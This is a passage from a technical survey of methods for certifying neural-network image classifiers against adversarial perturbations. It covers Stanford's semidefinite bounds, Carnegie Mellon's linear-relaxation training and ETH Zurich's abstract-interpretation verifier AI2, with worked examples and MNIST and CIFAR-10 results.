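On the small network from the first section, this gives a tighter bound than intervals did. The network's hidden units compute $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$, and its margin is the second hidden value minus the first, minus 0.5. The two slopes are $s_2 - s_1$ and $s_1 + s_2$, whose absolute values add up to twice the larger of $s_1$ and $s_2$, so $Q = 2$. At $x = (0.5, 0.4)$ the margin is 0.3, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$ it cannot fall below $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$. That is the true minimum, whereas intervals gave $-0.1$. The formula for $Q$ adds both units' contributions to each pixel's slope before taking absolute values, so those contributions can cancel.

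### The resemblance to MAXCUT

On a real network, nobody can compute $Q_j$ by trying every case. The expression is linear in each variable separately, so the maximum lies at a corner, where every $s_r$ is 0 or 1 and every $t_i$ is $-1$ or 1. A network with 500 hidden units has $2^{500}$ on–off patterns. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) proved in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* that the problem is MAXSNP-hard, so no fast algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the maximum on every network unless P equals NP.

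MAXCUT is a famous problem of the same type. The task is to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Each node $a$ has a label $y_a$, which is $+1$ if the node is in one group and $-1$ if it is in the other. An edge between nodes $a$ and $b$ runs between the groups exactly when $y_a y_b = -1$, so the number of such edges is a sum of terms that each involve a product of two labels.

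$Q_j$ takes this form after a change of variables. Write $s_r = (1 + s'_r)/2$, so that $s'_r$ is $-1$ or 1, and multiply the leftover constant by one extra sign $\tau$. (Flipping all the signs at once changes nothing, so one may always suppose that $\tau = 1$.) Collect the $N = n + h + 1$ signs in a vector $y$. Then

$$Q_j = \tfrac14 \max_{y \in \{-1,1\}^N} \; y^\top M_j\, y ,$$

where $M_j$ is a symmetric matrix. Its entry for pixel $i$ and hidden unit $r$ is $W_{ri} v_r$, its entry for pixel $i$ and $\tau$ is the sum of these over all the hidden units, and its other entries are zero.

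In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson had found a way of relaxing MAXCUT, and the Stanford group applied the same step. Replace each sign $y_a$ with a vector of length 1 in a space of $N$ dimensions, and each product $y_a y_b$ with the dot product of two such vectors. Signs are the special case in which all the vectors lie along one line. The dot products form a matrix $P$ with ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues, and every matrix of that description comes from some set of unit vectors. The relaxed problem is therefore a semidefinite program:

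$$Q_j \;\le\; \tfrac14 \max_P \Big\{ \sum_{a,b} (M_j)_{ab} P_{ab} \;:\; P \succeq 0,\; P_{aa} \le 1 \Big\}.$$

The symbol $P \succeq 0$ means that $P$ has no negative eigenvalues. Standard solvers can find the maximum in polynomial time.

For the small network, the relaxed value is $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41$, while the true $Q$ is 2. This lowers the guaranteed margin from 0.1 to about 0.06, which is still enough for a certificate.

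Goemans and Williamson proved that for MAXCUT the relaxed value is never more than about 14% above the true one. The Stanford group had no such guarantee for their own program and offered it as a heuristic. Wang and colleagues later proved that the program overshoots by at most a factor of Grothendieck's constant, which is below 1.783. When they tested it on MNIST networks with 8 and 16 hidden units, where they could try every on–off pattern, its answer was only 5% to 6% too high. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gave answers more than three times too high. So most of the looseness in Stanford's certificates probably came from letting the switches vary freely, which the group did before relaxing the problem.

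### Training on the largest eigenvalue

A trainer who wants a small $Q_j$ faces a minimisation over weights with a maximisation over matrices inside it. The dual turns the inner problem into another minimisation. Choose any non-negative numbers $c_1, \dots, c_N$. For every permitted $P$,

$$\sum_{a,b} M_{ab}P_{ab} \;=\; \sum_{a,b} \big(M - \mathrm{diag}(c)\big)_{ab} P_{ab} \;+\; \sum_a c_a P_{aa}.$$

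Since no $P_{aa}$ exceeds 1, the last sum is at most $\sum_a c_a$. The diagonal entries of $P$ add up to at most $N$, and so do its eigenvalues, which means that the first sum on the right is at most $N$ times the largest eigenvalue of $M - \mathrm{diag}(c)$, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. Writing $\lambda^+_{\max}$ for the largest eigenvalue or zero, whichever is greater,

$$Q_j \;\le\; \tfrac14 \Big[\, N\, \lambda^+_{\max}\big(M_j - \mathrm{diag}(c)\big) + \sum_a \max(c_a, 0) \Big].$$

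The best choice of $c$ gives exactly the value of the semidefinite program. In the small example, $N$ is 5. With every $c_a$ at zero, the largest eigenvalue is $\sqrt6$ and the bound on $Q$ is 3.06, so the certificate fails by 0.006. The best $c$ lowers the bound to 2.41, and the certificate succeeds.

The Stanford group added the bracketed expression for each of the 45 pairs of digits to the ordinary classification loss as a penalty, and ran gradient descent on the weights and the numbers $c$ together. The eigenvalue's gradient is simple to compute from its unit-length eigenvector $q$, because changing the entry $M_{ab}$ changes the eigenvalue at the rate $q_a q_b$. The Lanczos algorithm finds $q$ by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by trial vectors, without a full decomposition. The current weights and $c$ give a valid certificate at any point in training, even if $c$ is far from its best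 value, so the group could watch the guarantee improve from epoch to epoch and use it to tune settings. The $c$ reached by the end of training gave nearly the same bound as solving the semidefinite program in full.

For a network with 784 input pixels and 500 hidden units, each matrix has 1,285 rows. To save time, the group drew one digit at random for each update and penalised only the nine pairs that included it. They also found that some pairs of digits were the closest rivals much more often than others. They weighted the penalties by this frequency and revised the weights every 20 epochs, which lowered both the certified error and the attack error.

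### A bound without an image in it

$Q_j$ and the penalty depend only on the weights, not on $x$, which made the method computationally practical. At each training step, the penalty takes the same amount of computation for one image as for a thousand. After training, certifying a new image takes one run of the network and nine comparisons of a margin with a threshold. The thresholds scale with $\epsilon$, so the same $Q_j$ covers every radius, and an image is safe up to the smallest ratio $m_j(x)/Q_j$.

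The semidefinite bound has the same drawback as a global Lipschitz constant, because it uses one number for every input. When the input to the small network is $(0.2, 0.7)$, the first hidden unit is off throughout the box of radius 0.1, and interval bounds give the exact minimum of the margin, 0.2. The semidefinite bound gives only 0.16, because it allows for the first unit turning on. The calculation also ignores the constants added at each hidden unit, although they help determine which units can be on together.

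### What it achieved on MNIST

The group trained five networks, each with one hidden layer of 500 units, and tested them at radius 0.1. The first had ordinary training. The second and third had penalties on the size of the weight matrices, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) for the second and the spectral norm (the largest singular value) for the third. The fourth had adversarial training with PGD, and the fifth had the semidefinite penalty.

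The semidefinite network, whose 35% certified error was quoted earlier, misclassified 4.2% of unaltered digits and 15% or 16%, depending on the run, after PGD with five random starts. It also held up well against the Carlini–Wagner attack, though it was trained without any attacks. Under PGD, the networks with Frobenius and spectral penalties had errors above 35%, worse than the semidefinite network's guaranteed worst case.

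Adversarial training gave the lowest attack error, 11%, but the semidefinite programs for that network gave a certified error far above 11%. Solving them took about ten minutes for each pair of digits and eight hours in all. The bound was fairly tight on the network trained with the Frobenius penalty, but that network was not robust. On the network that Carnegie Mellon had trained against its own linear-programming bound, Stanford's certified error was 93%, which is close to no guarantee. Only the network trained with the semidefinite penalty had both a low attack error and a meaningful certificate.

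That could mean either that the other networks had weaknesses PGD had missed, or that the bound was too loose to show their robustness. In 2017 the group could not tell which, though it suspected the second.

### A second program for deeper networks

The first method handles only one hidden layer because a matrix of dot products can stand in only for products of two variables. With two hidden layers, each path from a pixel to the output passes through two switches, so the terms to be maximised are products of three variables, a $t$ and two different $s$. Wang and colleagues note that for general problems with triple products, nobody knows whether any fast algorithm stays within a constant factor of the true maximum.

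The group's second program, from November 2018, dropped slopes altogether. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, describe each ReLU by its values. If $z$ goes in and $a$ comes out, then $a = \max(0, z)$ is equivalent to

$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a\,(a - z) = 0 .$$

The last condition forces $a$ to equal either 0 or $z$, and the first two make it the larger one. The box is also a quadratic constraint, since a pixel $x$ lies between $l$ and $u$ exactly when $x^2 \le (l+u)x - lu$. No term multiplies more than two variables, however many layers the network has. As before, the relaxation replaces numbers with vectors and products with dot products. One large matrix covers the pixels and all the hidden units, and the problem now includes the image and the radius.

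Geometrically, the relaxation represents each variable by a vector, and the variable's value is that vector's projection onto a fixed unit vector $e$. The condition $a(a - z) = 0$ makes the vector $a$ perpendicular to $a - z$, so $a$ lies on a sphere that has $z$ as its diameter. If $z$ points along $e$, the largest possible projection of $a$ is the correct ReLU output. If $z$ tilts away from $e$, the sphere extends further along $e$ than $z$ does, so the projection of $a$ can exceed any real ReLU output. The box constraint limits the length of the input vectors, which limits the tilt.

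For a single ReLU, the semidefinite relaxation is no better than the linear relaxation that Ehlers and Carnegie Mellon used, and can be worse. Suppose the input can range from $-1$ to 3 and is actually 0, so the true output is also 0. The linear relaxation allows outputs up to 0.75, and the semidefinite one up to 0.87. The semidefinite relaxation's advantage appears with several units. Suppose two inputs each lie between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, and one ReLU receives their sum while another receives their difference. The largest possible total output is $2\epsilon$. The linear relaxation treats the two units separately and gives a bound of $3\epsilon$. The semidefinite program gives about $2.41\epsilon$, because it builds the sum and the difference from the same two vectors, so their lengths and directions constrain each other.

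The gap between the linear and semidefinite bounds widens as the network grows. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for a network with $n$ inputs, $h$ hidden units and random weights of $\pm1$, the linear bound is at least $\tfrac12 nh$, while the semidefinite bound almost always grows no faster than $h\sqrt n + n\sqrt h$. When $n$ and $h$ are equal, the linear bound is looser by a factor that grows like $\sqrt n$.

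For deeper networks, the program also needs a range for each hidden unit, which the group computed with interval propagation. Without those ranges, the certified error was above 90%.

### Certifying other people's networks

The second program was used only for verification, and its main result was for networks trained without it. On 1,000 random test digits at radius 0.1, it certified an error of at most 20% for the group's own earlier network, compared with 35% from the first bound. It also gave 20% for Carnegie Mellon's network, slightly better than the 22% from the linear bound that the network had been trained to minimise. The third network had three hidden layers and was trained with PGD. The linear bound could not certify any digits for this network, but the semidefinite program certified an error of at most 18%, compared with an attack error of 9%.

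The digits that survived PGD but had no certificate had an average margin of 1.2 after the attack, compared with 4.5 for the certified digits. A better attack might well have caused the network to misclassify some of the uncertified ones.

Each digit took about 25 minutes on a four-core processor, five times as long as the linear program. A thousand digits, one after another, would take more than 17 days, so training on this bound was infeasible. Large networks were also infeasible, because the memory needed with a standard solver grows as the fourth power of the number of units. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) puts the requirement at roughly 10 petabytes for a network with 10,000 units.

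The reviewers were divided on whether this mattered. NIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published their reports. One reviewer doubted that the method would ever work beyond "simple toy problems and toy architectures" and thought it belonged at a theory conference. Another called it a clear step forward because the networks did not have to be trained for verification, and considered it essentially a different approach from the group's first semidefinite program. The two methods do seem different, since they share very little beyond the step from signs or numbers to vectors.

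Two years later, Dathathri and colleagues, including the three Stanford researchers and several from DeepMind, removed the memory problem by returning to the idea behind the 2017 training penalty. They wrote the dual of the second program as a largest-eigenvalue problem and again used Lanczos, which needs only repeated passes through the network and memory proportional to the network's size. They also started from tighter ranges for the hidden units than intervals provide. The table gives attack and certified errors on the same three networks at radius 0.1, using 1,000 test digits for the 2018 figures and 500 for the 2020 figures.

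| Network trained with | Attack error, 2018 | Certified error, 2018 | Attack error, 2020 | Certified error, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's first bound | 15% | 20% | 13.6% | 14.8% |
| Carnegie Mellon's linear bound | 18% | 20% | 18.8% | 19.8% |
| PGD | 9% | 18% | 6.6% | 9.0% |

On the same problems, the new solver's bounds were slightly worse than the old one's, so the improvement came from the tighter ranges. The first row also shows that the network's true worst-case error was about 14%, so about 20 percentage points of the original 35% certificate were slack in the bound. The PGD network was the most robust of the three, as the attacks had suggested.

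The new solver also worked on convolutional networks. For one trained with PGD on MNIST, 87.8% of digits were both correctly classified and certified, compared with 0.4% using the linear relaxation. The network's accuracy under PGD attack was 95.2%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the largest network was 64.0% accurate under PGD attack, but the solver certified only 32.8% of the images and could take up to three hours on a single image. Dathathri and colleagues found that the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy grew with network size, and concluded that more memory and time alone would not close it.

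Depth is part of the reason. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, studied a variant of the attack problem in which the attacker looks for the smallest change that brings the network's output within a set distance of a target. He proved that, under mild conditions, the second semidefinite program solves this exactly for one hidden layer, but for several layers it usually does not. In tests on a convolutional network, the relaxation was always exact when he used only the first layer and never when he used two or more. His simplest example is one ReLU followed by another. The second ReLU changes nothing because its input is never negative, but it still adds a second sphere to the geometry, so the vectors can tilt away from $e$ at another point.

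## How did Carnegie Mellon turn a linear program into a second network?

Stanford's first bound dealt with slopes, which confined it to one hidden layer. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon worked with the values inside the network instead, and their method applied at any depth. They started from the set of all score vectors that an attacker can produce from one image:

$$\mathcal{Z}_\epsilon(x) = \{ f(x') : x' \in B_\epsilon(x) \}.$$

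Wong and Kolter call the set of all scores the network can produce under the allowed changes to an image the *adversarial polytope*. With ten classes, it is a region in ten-dimensional space, and the image is safe if the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the region. For a network with hidden layers, the region is usually not convex, so finding its worst point is as hard as exact verification. Wong and Kolter enclosed the region in a larger convex set and looked for the worst point in that set instead.

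Only the ReLUs stop the region from being convex, so only they need relaxing. Take a ReLU with input $z$ and output $a$, and suppose that $z$ is known to lie between $l$ and $u$. If $l$ is positive the unit is always on, and if $u$ is negative it is always off. Otherwise the unit is undecided, and the possible pairs $(z, a)$ form a bent line with its corner at the origin. The smallest convex set that contains this line is a triangle:

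$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

In the small network from the first section, the first hidden unit has the range $[-0.1, 0.3]$. When its input is 0, its true output is 0, but the triangle allows any value up to 0.075.

Ehlers had published the same three inequalities in May 2017 to aid his exact search. Wong and Kolter, at Carnegie Mellon, credit him but use the triangles in place of the search. They minimise the margin $m_j$ over the altered pixels and the input and output of every hidden unit, subject to the box, the linear layers and one triangle per undecided ReLU. Every constraint is linear, so this is a linear program. If its minimum is positive for every rival class $j$, the image has a certificate.

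### Two hundred million linear programs

Solvers handle a single linear program of this size quite well, but training would require an enormous number of them. The MNIST network that Wong and Kolter used had 4,804 hidden units, and each image requires nine programs, one per rival class. Each program also needs the bounds $l$ and $u$ for every ReLU. Solving further linear programs to minimise and maximise each unit's input gives the tightest bounds, and Ehlers did something similar to tighten his approximation. A formula gives exact bounds for the first layer, but the 1,668 units in later layers need two programs each, adding 3,336 per image. One pass through the 60,000 training images would therefore require about 200 million programs.

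In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues solved such programs exactly for networks that were already trained. Their experiments took more than 22 years of processor time.

### The backward pass

Wong and Kolter's method avoids solving the linear program, which they solved exactly only to check how tight their bound was. Any permitted choice of the dual variables gives a valid bound, as with Stanford's numbers $c$, so the method needs only a good choice that is quick to compute. Their main theorem shows how to compute one by expressing the permitted choices as the outputs of a second network. This network has the same weights as the first, runs from the scores back to the pixels, and is almost identical to *backpropagation*, the standard procedure for computing gradients.

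The backward network carries a weight for each unit, which records how the margin depends on that unit's output. (The signs below are the reverse of the original ones, which makes them easier to follow.) It starts at the scores with $+1$ for the correct class and $-1$ for the rival. At a linear layer it multiplies by the transposed weight matrix, exactly as backpropagation does. At a ReLU, an incoming weight $\hat\lambda_r$ becomes

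$$\lambda_r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if unit } r \text{ is always off,}\\[2pt] \hat\lambda_r & \text{if it is always on,}\\[2pt] \dfrac{u_r}{u_r - l_r}\,\hat\lambda_r & \text{if it is undecided and } \hat\lambda_r < 0,\\[6pt] \alpha_r\, \hat\lambda_r & \text{if it is undecided and } \hat\lambda_r \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

The first two cases are ordinary backpropagation. In the third, a larger output would lower the margin, so the attacker pushes the output up to the top edge of the triangle, which has slope $u_r/(u_r - l_r)$. In the fourth, the attacker wants a small output. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU, so $\alpha_r$ can be any number in that range.

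Write $\hat\lambda$ for the weights that finally reach the pixels, and $B$ for the sum of the network's constants, each multiplied by the weight that reached it. The bound on the margin is

$$J_j = \hat\lambda \cdot x + B - \epsilon \|\hat\lambda\|_1 - \sum_{r \text{ undecided},\; \lambda_r < 0} |l_r|\,|\lambda_r| .$$

The term with $\epsilon$ is the same formula as for a linear classifier. The last sum loosens the bound to account for ReLUs that could be either on or off. If every ReLU is known to be on or off, that sum is empty and the bound is exact.

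In the small network, the margin is the second hidden value minus the first, minus 0.5. The second unit is always on and keeps its weight of 1. The first is undecided, and $0.3/0.4 = 0.75$, so its weight changes from $-1$ to $-0.75$. The weights that reach the two pixels are then 0.25 and 1.75. At $x = (0.5, 0.4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$ the bound is

$$0.825 - 0.5 - 0.2 - 0.075 = 0.05 .$$

The certificate succeeds. The true minimum is 0.1, Stanford's relaxed bound was about 0.06, and intervals gave $-0.1$.

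A trainer could search for the best $\alpha_r$ for each undecided unit, and the first version of the paper, in November 2017, allowed for this. In practice Wong and Kolter usually set $\alpha_r = u_r/(u_r - l_r)$. An undecided unit then multiplies its weight by the same number whether that weight is positive or negative, so the whole backward pass is linear. Salman and colleagues describe this choice as replacing the two lower edges of the triangle in the original program with a single line parallel to the top edge. This admits negative outputs, which no ReLU can produce, down to $-0.075$ for the first unit of the small network.

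When Salman and colleagues solved the linear program exactly instead of using this shortcut, the certified radii were only slightly larger than those from the fixed $\alpha$. The closest adversarial examples that PGD could find were still 1.5 to 5 times as far away as the certified radius. Comparisons with an exact verifier showed a similar gap in the certified errors, so most of the looseness came from the triangles, and better optimisation could not remove it.

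### Where the ranges come from

The bound needs $l$ and $u$ for every hidden unit. Wong and Kolter got these from the same calculation, because the input to a hidden unit is the output of a smaller network formed by the earlier layers. For the first layer, the linear formula gives the range exactly. Those ranges determine which first-layer ReLUs are undecided, and a backward pass from each second-layer unit then bounds its input from below and above. The procedure continues layer by layer up to the scores. Since the pass is linear, the program can handle all the units of a layer together as one matrix and reuse the products from earlier layers.

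These ranges can be far tighter than those from interval propagation. The November version includes a test on a random network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs. At radius 0.05, the first output actually varied between 1.81 and 1.85, and the new bound was close to that. Interval propagation gave a range from $-11.68$ to 13.47. Wong and Kolter called such bounds "essentially vacuous" and saw no use for them in robust classification, and they were right for an untrained network like this one.

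Their own bound also weakened on random networks as the radius grew, because more units became undecided. Training counteracted this. On a network with one hidden layer, the certified error stayed within about 0.6 percentage points of the error under a single-step attack at every radius they tried, from 0.05 to 1. (At radius 1, the clean, attack and certified errors were all 81.80%, so the network had probably stopped responding to its input.)

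Calculating the ranges takes most of the computation. To add up the absolute values in $\|\hat\lambda\|_1$ for every unit in a layer, the program has to calculate how each unit depends on each pixel. This takes one pass through the network per pixel, plus one for every undecided unit in the earlier layers. Wong and Kolter described this step as the part of their method that scaled worst.

### From a bound to a loss

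The usual training loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the differences between scores. Replacing each margin with its lower bound therefore gives an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the box:

$$\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(x', y) \;\le\; \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-J_j}\Big).$$

If the small network has only two classes, its ordinary loss is 0.55, its true worst-case loss is 0.64, and this bound is 0.67. With more classes, the formula loosens the bound somewhat further, because it assumes the attacker can reach the worst point for every rival class at once, even though those points may differ.

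Training minimises the right-hand side by gradient descent. The gradient also passes through the calculation of $l$ and $u$, so training can adjust the weights to narrow the ranges and leave fewer units undecided. Standard software for training networks computes these gradients automatically.

The true label is unknown at test time, so to decide whether to flag an input, a user substitutes the predicted class for $y$ and checks whether any $J_j$ is negative. If an attacker has altered a correctly classified image by at most $\epsilon$ and changed the network's answer, the box around the altered image contains the original, which the network classifies differently. The calculation then cannot certify that the answer is constant across the box, so it always flags the input. It also raises false alarms, and the final errors on MNIST imply that it would flag between 4.0% and 5.8% of unaltered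 test digits.

### Results on four data sets

In the November version, a convolutional network for MNIST reached a certified error of 8.4% at radius 0.1. Its clean error was 2.9% and its error under PGD was 6.2%. Training took ten hours for 20 passes through the data. Wong and Kolter knew of only one comparable figure, the 35% in the very recent Stanford paper, which used a smaller network with no convolutions.

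Wong and Kolter published the final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2018. In it, they completed 100 training passes in about five hours on one graphics processor. They also added three data sets: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), HAR (smartphone sensor readings that show what a person is doing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

| Data set | Radius | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, certified training | PGD error, certified training | Certified error |
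|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

The SVHN row comes from the paper's summary table. The text instead gives a certified error of 42.09% and a PGD error of 34.52%, probably from a different training run.

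In every row except SVHN, the error under PGD was close to the certified error, so a stronger attack could have done little more damage. Without certified training, the certified error was 100% on all three image sets and 81.56% on HAR, so the bound was useless on most of these networks. For correctly classified digits, the largest certified radius was typically around 0.007 after ordinary training and around 0.1 after certified training.

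The guarantees reduced ordinary accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the error on unaltered images more than doubled, even though the radius was the same as on MNIST. Wong and Kolter saw no overfitting and suspected that the network was too small. A larger network was hard to try because training already took between a hundred and a thousand times as much computation as ordinary training. They described the method as completely infeasible for images as large as those in ImageNet, the standard large collection of photographs.

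### Estimating the bound instead of computing it

In May 2018, Wong and Kolter worked with two researchers from the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence to reduce the computation required. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) replaced the one pass per pixel with a few passes of random numbers.

The trick relies on the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution whose tails are so heavy that it has no average. If $R_1, R_2, \dots$ are independent draws from it, the weighted sum $\sum_i \hat\lambda_i R_i$ also follows a Cauchy distribution, stretched by a factor of exactly $\sum_i |\hat\lambda_i|$. The median size of such a sum equals that factor. The program can therefore send $k$ random vectors through the network and take the median of the results:

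$$\|\hat\lambda\|_1 \;\approx\; \operatorname{median}\big(|\hat\lambda \cdot R^{(1)}|, \dots, |\hat\lambda \cdot R^{(k)}|\big).$$

A variation of the same estimate handles the sum over undecided units. Both estimates require the backward pass to be linear, so the fixed $\alpha$ of 2017 made them possible.

Computing the pixel term exactly takes 784 passes for an MNIST image. Most of the experiments used 50 random vectors to estimate it instead, and on MNIST ten gave similar results. With ten vectors, training on the full dataset once took less than a minute on a single graphics processor. In a benchmark of one convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at around 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate took 0.96 seconds for 4.2 million units.

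An estimate can fall on the wrong side of the true value, so it certifies nothing. In the reviews that NIPS (2018) published, one referee objected to the word "provable" and proposed the title "Scaling adversarial defenses with statistical guarantees". The estimate is needed only in training, where an occasional error does no lasting harm, and this weakens the objection. After training, a user can compute the exact bound for each image. Where that takes too much computation, Wong and colleagues offer a different estimator that gives a valid bound with a chosen probability. For the 2017 MNIST network, a 99% guarantee requires ten batches of 200 random vectors and inflates each estimate by 28%. The referee accepted that this estimator was unnecessary at test time, but still wanted the paper to stress the probabilistic sense of the guarantee.

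The other technical advance was to make the backward network modular. Wong and colleagues derived a backward rule for each type of layer, so a program can assemble the backward network for almost any design, much as existing software assembles gradients. This extended the method to residual networks, in which some connections skip over layers. In the backward network, the same connections run the other way. Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales the values in a layer, loosened the bound because it centres those values near zero, where it is most likely to be unclear whether a ReLU is on or off.

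On MNIST at radius 0.1, the 2017 network now reached a certified error of 4.48% with exact training and 4.99% with 50 random vectors. The architecture and bound were the same as in the 5.82% result, so the improvement must have come from better training settings. A larger network reached 3.67%.

### Cascades and CIFAR-10

Larger networks helped less than one might expect because the term $\epsilon\|\hat\lambda\|_1$ penalizes the weights, often strongly enough to drive whole filters to zero and leave much of the extra capacity unused. Wong and colleagues responded by training networks in a *cascade*. After training the first network, they removed every training image it could certify, trained a second network on the rest, and repeated the process. At test time, the answer comes from the first network in the sequence that can certify its own prediction.

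| Radius on CIFAR-10 | Network | Certified error, single | Clean error, single | Certified error, cascade | Clean error, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Small | 52.75% | 38.91% | 39.35% | 39.35% |
| 2/255 | Large | 46.59% | 31.28% | 38.84% | 36.08% |
| 2/255 | Residual | 46.11% | 31.72% | 36.41% | 35.93% |
| 8/255 | Small | 79.25% | 72.24% | 71.71% | 71.71% |
| 8/255 | Large | 83.43% | 80.56% | 79.24% | 79.14% |
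| 8/255 | Residual | 78.22% | 71.33% | 70.95% | 70.77% |

The best previous certified error at 2/255 was 80%, from DeepMind's first paper, which did not train networks on its bound. The residual network had 107,496 hidden units, more than twenty times as many as the 2017 MNIST network. Sixty passes through the data took about 28 hours.

The cascade figures are weaker guarantees than the single-network ones. Suppose the first network certifies an image as a frog, and an attacker then alters the image within the radius. The first network still classifies it as a frog but may not be able to certify that answer, because the box around the altered image extends beyond the original box. The cascade then passes the image to the second network, which may certify it as a ship. Each certificate is correct for its own network, but the cascade's answer has changed. The cascade's 36.41% is therefore not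 a proven limit on the error rate under any attack at radius 2/255, unlike the single network's 46.11%.

At a radius of 8/255, which most work on attacks used, the best single network misclassified 71% of unaltered images. A network adversarially trained at that radius misclassified about 13% of unaltered images and 53% under the strongest known attacks, so few users would have preferred the certified one. On MNIST, increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.3 raised the small network's certified error from 4.99% to 43.10%. Later in 2018, DeepMind reached 8.21% at radius 0.3 by training with simple interval bounds, which Wong and Kolter had dismissed a year earlier.

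## How did ETH Zurich make program analysis trainable?

Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich trained networks on interval bounds before DeepMind did. They presented the idea at ICML in July 2018 as the simplest case of a more general method. They took the method from program analysis, the study of how to prove facts about software without running it on every possible input. The theory behind it, *abstract interpretation*, goes back to a 1977 paper by Patrick and Radhia Cousot.

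Abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of sets of values. Suppose a program reads a number between 1 and 10, doubles it, and divides 100 by the result. An analyser that tracks only ranges computes that the doubled number lies between 2 and 20. This range excludes zero, which proves, without testing individual inputs, that the program never divides by zero.

A trained network is also a program. It has no loops, which are the hard part of analysing ordinary software, but it can have tens of thousands of ReLUs, each of which is a small "if" statement.

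### Shapes in place of sets

An *abstract domain* is a family of shapes, each of which a computer can store as a finite list of numbers, with rules for calculating with them. Two functions connect the shapes to sets of points. *Abstraction* ($\alpha$) takes a set and returns a shape that contains it. *Concretisation* ($\gamma$) takes a shape and returns every point inside it.

Gehr, Mirman and colleagues illustrate this in *AI2* with four points in the plane: (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The smallest box around them contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, five of them spurious. A zonotope, a shape with slanted sides, contains seven, and a general polyhedron contains five. The choice of shape affects the bounds on the next calculation. A linear layer that computes $2x_1 - x_2$ gives at least $-1$ on all four points, but the analyser can only guarantee at least $-3$ from the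 box and at least $-2$ from the zonotope.

Each step $f$ of the program also needs an *abstract transformer* $f^\#$, which turns the shape before the step into a shape after it. (The word has nothing to do with the transformer networks behind language models.) The transformer is *sound* if it never loses a point that the real program could reach:

$$f(\gamma(a)) \subseteq \gamma(f^\#(a)) \quad \text{for every shape } a.$$

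Sound transformers compose. If $f_1^\#$ is sound for the first layer and $f_2^\#$ for the second, then

$$f_2(f_1(\gamma(a))) \;\subseteq\; f_2(\gamma(f_1^\#(a))) \;\subseteq\; \gamma(f_2^\#(f_1^\#(a))).$$

The first step uses the soundness of $f_1^\#$ and the second the soundness of $f_2^\#$. The same argument works for any number of layers. Analysing a new network therefore requires one sound rule per type of layer and no new proof about the whole network. If the final shape lies entirely in the region where the correct class has the highest score, the input is certified.

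Tightness does not carry over in the same way. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, point out that composing the best possible transformers for two steps may not give the best transformer for the two steps together. In the small network from the first section, for example, interval propagation used the tightest possible box at every step but still gave a lower bound of $-0.1$ for a margin that never falls below 0.1.

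### AI2, a verifier for trained networks

The ETH group's first system, AI2, came out at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2018. It verified networks that somebody had already trained. It could use several domains, but the most useful was the *zonotope*, which represents a vector of numbers as

$$\gamma = \{\, c + E e \;:\; e \in [-1,1]^m \,\}.$$

Here $c$ is the centre, and each of the $m$ numbers in $e$ is an unknown error between $-1$ and 1. The matrix $E$ records how strongly each number in the vector depends on each error. Two numbers can depend on the same error, which intervals cannot represent.

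In the small network, the pixels are $0.5 + 0.1e_1$ and $0.4 + 0.1e_2$. The two hidden units receive

$$z_1 = 0.1 + 0.1e_1 - 0.1e_2, \qquad z_2 = 0.9 + 0.1e_1 + 0.1e_2.$$

Subtracting the first from the second cancels the $e_1$ terms and gives $0.8 + 0.2e_2$, which ranges from 0.6 to 1.0. Separate intervals for $z_1$ and $z_2$ would have given 0.4 to 1.2. Zonotopes pass through linear layers without losing precision.

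Zonotopes lose precision at the ReLU. AI2 handled the units one at a time. For each one, it cut the zonotope into the part where the unit's input was negative and the part where it was not, set the unit to zero in the negative part, and enclosed both parts in a single new zonotope. Program analysts call the cut a *meet* and the enclosure a *join*. A slice of a zonotope is usually not a zonotope, and neither is the union of two, so both operations add spurious points. AI2 could reduce this loss by keeping up to $N$ zonotopes. When it had more than $N$, it merged two that lay close together.

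Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on *brightening*, in which an attacker may raise any pixel that is already within $\delta$ of full brightness. Ten images and six values of $\delta$ from 0.001 to 0.085 gave 60 properties to prove for each network. On their largest fully connected MNIST network, which had nine layers of 200 units, AI2 proved 11 of the 60 properties with boxes, 43 with single zonotopes, and 45 with sets of up to 64 zonotopes. Polyhedra should have been tighter still, but took several days even on the smallest networks.

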